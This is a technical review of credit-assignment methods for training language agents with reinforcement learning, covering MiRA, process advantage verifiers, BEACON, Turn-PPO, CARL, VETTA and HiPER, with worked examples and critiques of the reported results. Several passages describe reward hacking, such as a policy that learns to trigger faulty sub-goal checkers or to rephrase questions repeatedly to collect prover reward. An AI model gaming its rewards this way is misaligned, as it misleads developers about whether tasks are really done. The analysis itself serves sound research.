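The progress model, which the paper calls the potential critic, is a copy of Gemma 3 12B (an open Google model with 12 billion parameters) that outputs a number between 0 and 1. It reads the goal, all the actions so far and the current page, and is trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction $P(s)$ and the label. Its first training data came from two earlier agents' attempts at 1,237 tasks. According to the main text, these attempts ranged from early failures to complete successes, but the appendix and its pseudocode keep only successful attempts of fewer than 15 steps.

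Trained on that data, $P(s)$ estimates how far along a successful attempt would be on this page. It does not estimate the chance of success, because a model trained only on successful attempts cannot learn which pages lead to failure. MiRA therefore trains a second critic, $V(s)$, on final outcomes to predict the chance of success.

The potential critic adds to the reward:

$$r'=r+\alpha\,[P(s')-P(s)]$$

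In the example above, a perfect potential critic with α = 0.3 would pay 0.05 at each of the first four steps and 0.02 at each of the last five. The advantage then mixes two estimates:

$$A=\lambda\,[\,r'+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,]+(1-\lambda)\,[\,G'-V(s)\,]$$

where $G'$ is the return computed from the shaped rewards. Here λ = 1 means the one-step estimate alone, the reverse of its meaning in GAE. The policy trains by regression. For each recorded action, the loss compares the advantage with a multiple of the log-ratio between the policy's probability for the action and that of a reference copy, and shrinks the squared gap. This allows MiRA to reuse old attempts. Training runs in six phases, with new tasks each time that resemble the ones the agent has just failed.

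Suppose a task has a 0.1 chance of success at the start, and an attempt completes three of its four sub-goals before failing. Without shaping, the full-return estimate for the first action is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. With shaping, using α = 0.3, γ = 1 and a final progress prediction of 0.75, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.1 = +0.125. Shaping lets MiRA learn from the failed attempt, but only because the attempt keeps its progress reward after failing.

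### Results on WebArena-Lite

WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 web tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and a code repository. The paper's abstract highlights a rise in success rate from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Most of that rise came from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning. The like-for-like comparisons start from the fine-tuned model.

| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Success rate (%) |
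|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DigiRL | 33.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then WebRL | 35.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then MiRA | 43.0 |

DigiRL and WebRL, two earlier reinforcement learning methods for agents, don't reward sub-goals. MiRA outperformed WebRL on tasks involving the code repository, the shop and its admin pages, and a discussion forum. The two tied at 30.8 per cent on map tasks.

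MiRA's score of 43.0 per cent on 165 tasks has a standard error of about 3.9 points. If we treat the evaluations as independent, its gain over fine-tuning is 12.1 points with a standard error of 5.3, and its gain over WebRL is 7.9 points with a standard error of 5.4. Only the gain over fine-tuning is fairly convincing, although comparing the methods task by task might reduce the standard errors. The paper's task counts for the five sites add up to 155, not 165. MiRA's site scores correspond to 71 successes, which is 43.0 per cent of 165 and 45.8 per cent of 155, so the average appears to include ten unlisted tasks that the agent failed.

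Wang and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed, averaging three trials of each. Without the potential critic, the success rate levelled off at about 35 per cent. With only one-step estimates, it fell from 31 to about 25 per cent in the early phases and later recovered to just over 37 per cent. They attribute the fall to the success critic, which was poorly calibrated at first, so the policy learned from its errors. As in the old-account example, bootstrapping did less harm as the critic improved.

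The eight-point gap between full MiRA and the version without the potential critic is the best evidence for the progress reward, but part of the gap may come from how the success critic handles discounting. The critic learns the undiscounted chance of success, while the experiments discount rewards by 0.9 per step. In a successful attempt of 15 steps, the final reward adds only 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, to the first action's return. If the critic predicts 0.4 at the start, the full-return estimate for that action is 0.23 − 0.4 = −0.17, even though the attempt succeeded. Steady progress rewards would add about 0.16 and almost cancel this. If the code follows the published formulas, the potential critic is partly making up for the discount, and a success critic trained on discounted returns would be a useful extra comparison.

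### Does the progress reward leave the goal unbiased?

Wang and colleagues claim that the potential critic does not bias the policy away from finishing the task, but their arguments do not establish this. They point out that the success critic trains only on real outcomes, that the potential critic affects only an added term, and that its labels come from successful attempts. Even if the success critic is accurate, the policy still trains on an advantage that includes the progress reward.

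An added term is harmless if it cancels over an attempt, as in the potential-based shaping of the previous section. The paper's appendix contains a proof of this for the reward $\gamma P(s')-P(s)$, but MiRA's formula leaves out γ. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.3 and a progress score of 1/3 for the logged-in page, logging in adds a reward of 0.1, and logging out a step later subtracts 0.1, discounted to 0.09. Each round trip therefore has a net gain of 0.01, which is small next to a reward of 1 and disappears if γ is restored.

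It matters more that the published formula leaves out the final correction, because failed attempts then keep their progress reward. In the previous section's example, this put policy B, which finishes fewer tasks, ahead of policy A once α exceeded 1/3, just above MiRA's value of 0.3.

Fitting the potential critic to successful attempts does not prevent this, because failed attempts earn progress rewards too. MiRA's replay buffer stores only successes, but its pseudocode trains the policy on these together with all the new attempts from each phase, including failures. Wang and colleagues argue that a sub-goal unrelated to success would lose its influence, since the potential critic could not fit it well. But we can't tell from successes alone whether a sub-goal is related to success. The agent opens the right website in nearly every attempt, successful or not, and would still earn the full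 share of progress for doing so.

The appendix reports what happened as α increased:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 30.9 | 31.5 | 36.4 | 28.5 | 25.5 |

Wang and colleagues chose 0.3. They attribute the drop at higher values to the agent overfitting to sub-goal progress at the expense of finishing the task. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the progress reward does not bias the policy. Noise could also contribute to the drop, because the success critic does not predict the progress rewards and so cannot subtract them.

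The paper describes this as a search on held-out validation tasks from WebArena-Lite, but every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 165, the size of the full test set. The search may have used the test tasks, and if so, the 43.0 per cent is somewhat inflated.

MiRA also changed how the agent failed. The agent got stuck partway in about 21 per cent of attempts, compared with 33 per cent after fine-tuning alone, but the share of attempts that ended with a wrong answer rose to about 31 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that trained agents favour ending an attempt because successful endings receive such a large reward, and that the judge model often accepts the right page without checking the answer. The progress labels may add to this, because every attempt in the potential critic's first training set ends in a correct exit with a label of 1, so the critic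 initially sees no wrong exits.

### Progress as another policy's chance of success

Progress can be measured without naming any sub-goals. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define the progress of a step in a maths solution as the change it makes to the chance of reaching the right answer. They measure that chance for a second policy, the prover, which takes over at that point and tries to finish. If $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\mu$ the prover, each step's update has the weight

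$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The prover has to differ from the policy. If they are the same, this weight equals $(1+\alpha)A^\pi$ plus a baseline, so the average update points in the same direction as with the final reward alone. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds after both good and bad steps, so its advantages are close to zero. The same is true of a very weak prover, because it fails after both.

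One way to build a prover is to let the policy make $K$ attempts and keep the best. If the policy's chance of success is $p$, the prover's is $1-(1-p)^K$. With four attempts, a step that raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the prover's chance from 0.19 to 0.34, an increase about three times as large. With 32 attempts, a step that raises $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5 barely changes the prover's chance, which is above 0.999 both before and after the step. When Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

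The paper shows theoretically, for an idealised policy stored as a table, that a good prover distinguishes clearly between the steps the policy actually takes and does not rank them too differently from the policy itself. A weaker model can meet both conditions. The reinforcement learning experiments trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both.

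A trained model called a process advantage verifier predicts the prover's advantages, so training does not need fresh attempts at every step. Its training labels come from Monte Carlo continuations by the prover. On the MATH questions, policies trained with these verifiers scored more than 7 points higher than those trained with outcome rewards alone, and needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

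This reward can also change what the policy learns, though in a different way from MiRA's. Over a whole solution, the prover's advantages add up to the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the start. If each step received credit for its own change and all later ones, the extra term would act only as a baseline, like the shaping rewards in the previous section. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own change. A step that lowers the policy's chance of success by 0.1 and raises the prover's by 0.2 therefore gets a net credit of +0.1 when α = 1. This encourages the policy to try steps that it can't yet finish from, which is harmful if it never learns to do so.

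### Milestones without a progress model

Some environments report finished subtasks directly. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents BEACON, which uses these reports and has no learned critic. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, it uses hand-written patterns to detect events such as picking up an object or heating it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it detects page changes that lead towards the target product. ScienceWorld, a text game about experiments, reports its own sub-goals.

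BEACON cuts each attempt into segments at these milestones. If a segment ends in a milestone at step $t_k$, an action at step $t$ in that segment receives a reward of $R\,\gamma^{t_k-t}$, where $R$ is the milestone reward and γ = 0.95. Actions after the last milestone receive nothing. The segment advantage is this reward minus the average reward per step in the same segment across all attempts that reached the milestone. BEACON adds the segment advantage to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole attempt.

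Suppose one attempt reaches a milestone in 3 steps and another in 10, with $R$ = 1. Their average rewards per step are 0.95 and 0.80, so the baseline is about 0.88. The action that reaches the milestone gets +0.12 in both attempts. The first action gets +0.03 in the short attempt and −0.25 in the long one. So the segment advantage favours reaching the milestone quickly, whether or not the attempt later succeeds.

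With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, BEACON succeeded on 91.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8 for GRPO. On WebShop the scores were 75.6 and 56.8, and on ScienceWorld 45.3 and 21.1. The largest headline gain is on long ALFWorld tasks, at 92.9 per cent compared with 53.5. However, every method's score on long tasks is identical to its score on the task type that asks for two objects, so the comparison by length is also a comparison by task type.

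All of BEACON's experiments used one random seed, and each evaluation used 128 samples. One ablation indicates how noisy the results are. Setting γ to 1 gives every action in a finished segment the same reward. That reward equals the baseline, so the segment advantage is zero and the published method reduces to GRPO. This version scored 71.8 per cent on ALFWorld, close to GRPO's 72.8, but 64.1 on WebShop, where GRPO scored 56.8. Unless the code differs from the formula, the 7.3-point gap on WebShop is between two runs of the same method.

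### When the sub-goals are wrong

| Method | Source of the sub-goals | Evidence on bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| MiRA | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes and checks four per task | No test with corrupted sub-goals |
| Process advantage verifiers | None; a prover's chance of success takes their place | Provers that are too weak or too strong add little |
| BEACON | Hand-written detectors or signals from the environment | Tests with missing and random milestones |

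Missing sub-goals mostly weaken the signal. When Wang and colleagues hid half of BEACON's milestones at random, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent, still ten points above GRPO. When they replaced the real milestones with five random positions, success was 74.2 per cent, about the same as GRPO. The equivalent problem in MiRA is a first sub-goal that the agent can't reach. The agent then receives almost no progress reward, and training relies on the final reward again.

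A sub-goal that passes when it shouldn't is more dangerous, because the policy can learn to trigger it. In the invoice task, a checker for "logged in" passes even when the agent logs in to the old account, which has no invoices, and a progress model that has seen only successful log-ins may well score that page highly. Random milestones don't test for this, since no action reliably produces them. Process advantage verifiers carry a similar risk if the prover is badly chosen. Setlur and colleagues tried rewarding the policy with a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned to rephrase the question repeatedly, because the prover could still succeed after each rephrasing.

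Even correct milestones can mislead if only they earn reward. BEACON's detectors work on observable events, so they make few mistakes about whether an object was picked up or heated. But when Wang and colleagues removed the advantage for the whole attempt and kept only the segment advantages, success on ALFWorld dropped to 23.4 per cent, far below GRPO, as the policy learned to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later. On WebShop, where reaching a milestone usually means getting closer to buying the right product, the same version still reached 67.9 per cent.

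## Should credit be estimated for a token, a turn, a subtask or the whole trajectory?

For agents that use tools or act over many turns, the evidence mostly favours estimating credit for each turn, or for each stretch between tool events. This works only if the critic is accurate at the start and end of each turn or stretch. If it isn't, assigning one credit value to the whole trajectory is safer. Few experiments have varied only the unit of credit, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

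### The argument for local credit

Whole-trajectory credit assigns every step the final reward minus the value at the start. In a successful attempt, training therefore reinforces the mistakes along with the good decisions. Local credit instead treats each segment as one step and uses the one-step residual. The credit $A_k$ of segment $k$ is the value at its end minus the value at its start, except that for the last segment the final reward replaces the value at the end.

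Suppose an attempt has four segments, which could be turns or subtasks. The values at the start of each are 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and the task succeeds. The table also includes the λ = 1 estimate for each segment, which is the final reward minus the value at the start of that segment.

| Segment | Change in value | Local credit (λ = 0) | Credit at λ = 1 | Whole-trajectory credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
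| 1 | 0.5 → 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 → 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 → 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 → success | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

The local credits add up to 0.5, the final reward minus the starting value. Segment 2 cut the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.2, and only local credit discourages it in this attempt. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) points out more generally that if the reward is 0 or 1 and the critic's outputs lie between 0 and 1, two segments of the same attempt cannot get credit of opposite signs at λ = 1.

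As in the invoice task, credit at λ = 1 is still right on average, but noisier. With exact values, we can work out how much noise local credit removes. Each segment's credit averages zero given everything that came before it, so the credits of different segments are uncorrelated. The variance of the final reward therefore splits into one share per segment:

$$V(s_0)\,\big(1-V(s_0)\big)=\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[A_k^2\big]$$

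Here the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under whole-trajectory credit, the update for every segment has the full variance of 0.25. Local credit leaves each update with only the variance from its own segment, which averages 0.25/N for N segments. Later luck no longer affects the credit for earlier steps, and the benefit grows with N.

### Why the boundary values must be accurate

The argument holds only if the critic's values at the boundaries are accurate. Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 instead of 0.2 at the end of segment 2. Segment 2 then gets +0.1 and segment 3 gets −0.2, so training encourages the mistake and discourages the recovery. The credits still add up to 0.5, so checking their sum would not reveal the error.

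An error in the critic's value at one boundary raises the credit of one neighbouring segment and lowers the credit of the other by the same amount. If the critic is too high by the same amount at every boundary, the error cancels in every segment except the last, where it acts only as a baseline. The critic's accuracy therefore matters mainly for the differences between successive values.

This makes very small units risky. A search that finds the right page might raise the chance of success by 0.2, while most tokens in the query change it by less than 0.001. If the critic's error varies by 0.05 from one point to the next, its estimates still show that the search helped, but its credit for single tokens is mostly noise. The problem may be milder in practice because errors at adjacent tokens are often similar and partly cancel.

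### From tokens to turns

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats each complete response as one action. The critic predicts one value per turn, just before the response begins. GAE then takes one step per turn, so all the tokens in a response share the same advantage. Li and colleagues argue that this suits the critic better, because a token-level critic has to fit two kinds of step. Most steps add one token to the state, but the step after a response adds a whole page of output from the environment.

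Estimating credit per turn also makes λ easier to use, because λ shrinks the weight of later residuals once per turn instead of once per token. At λ = 0.9, a residual five turns later still has a weight of 0.59. Li and colleagues therefore kept γ and λ at 1 for token-level PPO, but found that γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well for Turn-PPO.

The experiments compared the methods' average rewards on WebShop, the simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

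| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO's gains over token-level PPO are small on WebShop and clearer on Sokoban, but the two methods differ in more than the unit of credit. Li and colleagues tuned γ and λ only for Turn-PPO, and they also applied PPO's clipping rule to turns instead of tokens. If training makes each of 200 tokens 0.1 per cent more likely, the whole response becomes 22 per cent more likely. That exceeds a 20 per cent limit on the turn, while the same limit on single tokens would have no effect. Turn-PPO clipped far more often, so some of its stability may come from more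 cautious updates.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with larger gaps. On a visual version of Sokoban with a reward only for solving the puzzle, token-level PPO succeeded 35.4 per cent of the time and Turn-PPO 78.1 per cent. On ScienceWorld, the text game about experiments, the scores were 40.6 and 50.7 per cent. But token-level PPO was slightly better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop. Turn-PPO again clipped whole responses, so these results have the same limitation.

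A method can also estimate credit for both turns and tokens. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that see images. Its two-level GAE computes an advantage for each turn, then passes it down to the tokens, with one discount factor across turns and another within them. The full method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on five tasks from 0.21 to 0.82. It also rewards the model for describing the scene correctly, so we can't tell from this gain how much the two-level credit contributed.

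### Segments inside a single response

A long maths solution contains no replies from an environment, so the boundaries have to come from the text. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, start a new segment wherever the model produces a token to which it had given a probability below 0.2. The idea is that an unlikely token often marks a new step in the reasoning. The advantage follows GAE's usual recursion, except that λ applies only at boundaries:

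$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda_t\hat A_{t+1},\qquad \lambda_t=\begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if token } t+1 \text{ starts a new segment}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each token's advantage estimate bootstraps only from the critic's values at later segment boundaries, because its predictions at the tokens in between cancel. Each token still gets its own advantage, because the estimate subtracts the critic's value at that token. With λ = 0.95 and a boundary every 50 tokens, a residual 1,000 tokens later has a weight of 0.36, while ordinary GAE with the same λ would give it almost no weight.

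Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 17,000 maths problems and tested it on four sets of competition questions. Their method averaged 40.98 per cent, compared with 38.76 for PPO with λ = 1 and 38.89 for PPO with a λ that moves closer to 1 as responses get longer. All three methods used the same critic pre-training, clipping rule and data, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons. However, it tests where to bootstrap more than how many tokens should share an advantage. The gain is also only about two points, the table has no error bars, and two of the test sets have only 30 questions each.

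They also checked their estimates against a reference advantage, which they computed for stretches of text by running 32 fresh continuations from each end and taking the difference in success rates. Their estimates correlated with this reference better than GAE's did at any λ they tried. However, every token in a stretch has the same reference advantage, which may favour methods that smooth credit over segments.

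The paper's theory supports longer segments, but less strongly than it first appears. It assumes that the critic's error at step $t$ is at most $\alpha e^{(T-t)/\beta}$, where $T$ is the length of the response, so the allowed error shrinks towards the end. For segments of equal length $M$, the bias of the first advantage is then at most

$$\alpha e^{T/\beta}\left[1+\frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/\beta}-\lambda}\right]$$

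The 1 in the brackets comes from the prediction at the starting position, which is only a baseline and does not bias the average update. The fraction comes from bootstrapping. It shrinks as $M$ grows and is zero at λ = 1 for any $M$. Because the bound leaves out noise, which bootstrapping is meant to reduce, it is smallest with no bootstrapping. Gong and colleagues found in early experiments that equal-length segments, the case covered by the theorem, did not make learning more efficient, so the position of the boundaries seems to matter as well as their number.

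### Segments between tool events

Tool use provides clearer boundaries. In Kumar and colleagues' method, CARL, each tool call creates two segments: the search query or code that the model writes, and the short note of what matters that it writes after seeing the output. The note replaces the raw output in the model's context. The last segment gives the answer. The critic predicts a value at every boundary, and CARL uses λ = 0, so the credit for each segment is the change in predicted value across it.

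In one failed attempt, the model needed a film director's date of birth. Its search found a passage with the director's name and birth year, but its note recorded only the name. The search received +0.28 credit and the note −0.22, whereas whole-trajectory credit would have penalised both.

On three sets of search questions, CARL averaged 42.2 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model. Search-R1, an earlier method that trains with token-level PPO, averaged 35.5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because CARL also changes how the model uses tools. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model are more informative because they keep the tool interface and the notes, and average three training runs over five sets of questions.

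| Version of CARL | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Tool-event segments, λ = 0 | 48.0 |
| Tool-event segments, λ = 0.1 | 48.1 |
| Tool-event segments, λ = 0.5 | 44.8 |
| Tool-event segments, λ = 1 | 40.9 |
| Query and note merged into one segment, λ = 0 | 46.0 |
| Same number of boundaries, at line breaks, λ = 0 | 43.6 |
| Same number of boundaries, at random tokens, λ = 0 | 42.2 |
| Token-level GAE, λ = 0.95 | 40.4 |

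The first four rows keep the segments fixed and change only λ. Moving from local credit to the final outcome lowers performance by about seven points, which is the strongest evidence here for local estimation. The token-level result is harder to interpret because that run changes both the unit and λ, and a λ of 0.95 per token is a poor setting for long responses. There was no token-level run at λ = 0 or λ = 1.

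The position of the boundaries also mattered. The version that merged the query and the note had fewer boundaries, but it beat both versions that placed the full number arbitrarily. With a perfect critic, credit would be right on average wherever the boundaries were. A learned critic may detect a change in value more easily at a tool event, because new information arrives there. The arbitrary boundaries also no longer separate the query from the note, which probably explains part of why those versions did worse.

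The critic's accuracy mattered as much as λ. Kumar and colleagues normally train the critic before the policy, on a chosen mix of questions that the model can and cannot answer without tools. Without this preparation, CARL's average fell from 48.0 to 39.8, slightly below the λ = 1 version with a prepared critic. The critic and the policy share most of their layers, so an untrained critic may also have damaged the policy directly. CARL overtook Search-R1's PPO only once its critic explained about 60 per cent of the variance in outcomes, which took about 100 training steps with the larger model and 150 with the smaller one.

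### Adding token credit within a turn

Turn-level credit treats a response as a block, even if one word in a search query made all the difference. Two methods from October 2026, VETTA and Multiscale Policy Optimization, set the average credit of each response at the turn level and then adjust it for individual tokens. For token $j$ of response $k$, both use

$$A_{k,j}=A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\Big(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\overline{A}_k^{\text{tok}}\Big)$$

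where $\overline{A}_k^{\text{tok}}$ is the average token advantage in the response and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Subtracting the average ensures that the token adjustments add up to zero within the response.

VETTA's critic has separate outputs for turn values and token values. On WebShop, Chen and colleagues varied the credit given to the policy while keeping the clipping rule and the critic's design fixed. They also trained critics on only one of the two kinds of value. The table gives success rates in per cent.

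| Credit for the policy | Critic trained on both values | Critic trained on one value |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 67.4 | 44.8 |
| Turn | 59.8 | 68.0 |
| Turn plus token, without subtracting the average | 55.0 | not applicable |
| Turn plus token, with the average subtracted | 72.8 | not applicable |

The better unit depended on how the critic was trained. Token credit beat turn credit when the critic learned both token and turn values, but turn credit scored 23 points higher when each critic learned only the values for its own unit. Part of the gap may also be chance, since the paper's error bars come from sampling the same trained model three times and don't measure variation between training runs.

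The token adjustment depends on the critic more than it seems to. VETTA sets γ and λ to 1 at the token level, which makes each token's advantage the return from its response onward minus the value predicted before that token. All the tokens in a response share that return, so it cancels when the average is subtracted:

$$A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\overline{A}_k^{\text{tok}}=\overline{V}_k-V_{k,j}$$

Suppose the critic predicts 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 before four successive tokens. Before multiplying by $\alpha$, the adjustments are +0.15, +0.15, −0.15 and −0.15, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. The first token gets the same bonus as the second, even though the second caused the rise. The average $\overline{V}_k$ also depends on tokens the policy has not yet written when it chooses token $j$, so it is not an ordinary baseline, and an error in it can bias the update even though λ is 1. On WebShop,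 $\alpha$ was 3, which triples the effect.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single token-level critic. It sums the critic's one-step residuals within each turn, which leaves only the difference between the values at the starts of successive turns. GAE then applies λ once per turn. It also weights each update by the change in the probability of the whole response, but keeps a separate advantage for each token.

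They focus on turns because, in one search agent's training run, differences between turns made up a median of 89.5 per cent of the variance in the critic's predictions within an attempt. The true values may not follow the same pattern, though. A critic that had failed to learn which words matter would also give nearly constant predictions within a turn.

Ren and colleagues also prove that token-level updates have a weaker guarantee of improvement. Let Δ limit how far training may change the distribution of whole responses, measured by KL divergence. With $N$ turns of at most $L$ tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the token-level guarantee has an extra penalty of $N(L-1)\Delta$. For 10 turns, 500 tokens and Δ = 0.01, this is about 50, far more than the largest possible reward, so the bound guarantees nothing, but token-level updates may still work well. The paper reports gains on search,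 tool-use and automation tasks with a method that changes both the advantages and the update rule.

### The case for one decision per response

SPPO, a method from 2026, treats the whole response as one decision on the grounds that token-level credit is unstable. The reward is 0 or 1 and the critic's prediction $V(s_0)$ is the baseline, so each response has a single advantage, $R-V(s_0)$. This requires only one prediction per attempt, and there is no need to divide the response into reasoning steps.

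Some of the results above support this position. In Gong and colleagues' maths experiments, GRPO, which assigns credit uniformly, scored 38.08 per cent, close to the 38.76 per cent of PPO with λ = 1. However, GRPO became unstable after about 400 steps, and its score was measured at that point, while PPO trained for 600 steps. GRPO also crashed in three of Li and colleagues' five settings. None of the three changes they tried prevented the crashes, which they attribute to uniform credit and noisy estimates. These failures don't count directly against SPPO, because a method with one decision per response can use a critic instead of GRPO's group average.

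We can estimate when each approach should win. Suppose the critic's errors bias a segment's local credit by $b$, however many attempts are collected. Whole-trajectory credit has no such bias, but a segment that ends at a value of $V$ leaves noise with variance $V(1-V)$, and averaging over $n$ attempts through similar states divides that variance by $n$. The two mean squared errors are equal when

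$$n=\frac{V(1-V)}{b^2}$$

Segment 1 of the example ends at a value of 0.7. Whole-trajectory credit becomes more accurate after 21 attempts if $b$ is 0.1, and after 525 if $b$ is 0.02. Language models rarely revisit the same state, so $n$ is small unless similar situations come up across many tasks. A small $n$ favours local credit as long as the critic's errors are small compared with the real differences between segments.

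A decisive experiment would measure $b$ with fresh continuations, then compare training with local and whole-trajectory credit over several training runs, using the same critic, clipping rule and data. Gong and colleagues measured $b$ this way for maths solutions of up to 8,192 tokens, and Kumar and colleagues ran the controlled training comparison for tool use with at most 15 segments. Their results favour local credit at those lengths, but no comparable test exists yet for agents that work for hundreds of turns.

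Segment Policy Optimization, like VinePPO, estimates values from fresh continuations from each boundary instead of using a critic. HiPER keeps a critic but gives it separate outputs for choosing a subtask and for carrying it out.

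## How can a critic judge both the choice of a subtask and its execution?

A critic can judge the choice of a subtask separately from its execution by predicting value before and after the agent commits to the subtask. The change between those predictions measures the choice, and what happens after the commitment measures the execution. HiPER, a 2026 training method for language agents, uses such a critic and clearly beat PPO and GRPO on two benchmarks. It also changed the prompt and the reward, so its experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the critic.

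### Subtasks as extended actions

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, treat a subtask as an extended action called an option. An option has three parts: the states where it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

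If option $o$ starts in state $s_0$ and runs for $k$ steps, its value is

$$Q(s_0,o)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{k-1}+\gamma^k V(s_k)\big]$$

where $k$ can differ from one attempt to the next. The agent chooses again only at $s_k$, so a task of 50 turns might involve just five or six choices of option.

For a language agent, an option is usually a line of text, such as "find the list of invoices". There is no fixed set of options, and the same model often writes the sub-goal and carries it out.

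### Bad choices and bad execution

Suppose the agent in the invoice task has just logged in and is in a state with a value of 0.5. A few turns later it is on a page with a value of 0.2. The agent may have chosen a poor sub-goal, or chosen a good one and clicked the wrong link. A critic with one value per state gives the whole segment −0.3 in both cases, because $V(s)$ averages over the sub-goals the policy might choose in state $s$.

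A prediction made after the choice but before the first action splits the change into two parts:

$$V(s')-V(s)=\underbrace{V(s,o)-V(s)}_{\text{choice}}+\underbrace{V(s')-V(s,o)}_{\text{execution}}$$

If the agent chose to search the help pages and $V(s,o)$ is 0.2, the choice accounts for the entire loss. If it chose to open the invoices menu and $V(s,o)$ is 0.6, the choice gets +0.1 and the execution −0.4.

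*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar split between turns and tokens. Its turn-level critic predicts value before and after each response, and the difference becomes the reward for the tokens in that response. The critic trains on all past attempts with bootstrapped targets. It can also score responses that the agent never sent to the environment, which reduces interaction with the environment but makes every policy update depend on the critic. Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer was about 100 times as sample-efficient as methods such as PPO that train only on fresh attempts. However, ArCHer has no sub-goals that last for several turns, so it can't separate a bad plan from bad execution.

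### HiPER's three decisions

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write three things every turn: KEEP or SWITCH, the current sub-goal, and an action. The model copies the old sub-goal after KEEP and writes a new one after SWITCH. A segment is a run of turns with the same sub-goal. The model receives no examples of good sub-goals and doesn't plan the whole task in advance.

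HiPER's critic is one network with two outputs, called heads. The planning head, $V^{\text{high}}(s)$, predicts the return if the agent chooses a new sub-goal now. The execution head, $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$, predicts the return if sub-goal $o$ is active. The second head adds very few parameters, and HiPER used about 0.8 per cent more memory per GPU than PPO.

The critic supplies a separate advantage for each decision. For actions, HiPER applies GAE within the segment, using the residual

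$$\delta_t^{\text{low}}=\big[r_t+\gamma N_t\big]-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o)$$

Here $N_t$ is the predicted value of the next state, which is normally $V^{\text{low}}(s_{t+1},o)$. At the last turn of a segment it is $V^{\text{high}}(s_{t+1})$, because the agent is about to choose its next subtask. This connects the two levels by giving the last action credit for leaving the agent in a good position to start that subtask.

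For sub-goals, HiPER treats each segment as one step. If segment $k$ starts at turn $b_k$, lasts $D_k$ turns and earns a discounted reward of $R_k$, its residual is

$$\delta_k^{\text{high}}=R_k+\gamma^{D_k}V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}})-V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k})$$

and GAE then runs over segments. For the choice between KEEP and SWITCH, the advantage is

$$A_t^{\text{switch}}=(q_t-\beta_t)\,\big[V^{\text{high}}(s_t)-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o_{t-1})\big]$$

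where $q_t$ is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and $\beta_t$ is the policy's probability of switching. The bracket compares starting a new sub-goal with continuing the old one.

### A two-segment attempt

The attempt below starts just after the log-in and fails at the end. The values are invented and γ = 1. HiPER's experiments used λ = 0.95 at both levels.

| Turn | What the agent does | Value before the action | Value after it | Credit for the action, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 |
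|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses "search the help pages" and types a good query | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.48 |
| 2 | Keeps the sub-goal and follows a link to the list of invoices | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 3 | Switches to "open the newest invoice" and sorts by date | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.85 |
| 4 | Keeps the sub-goal and opens the wrong invoice | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

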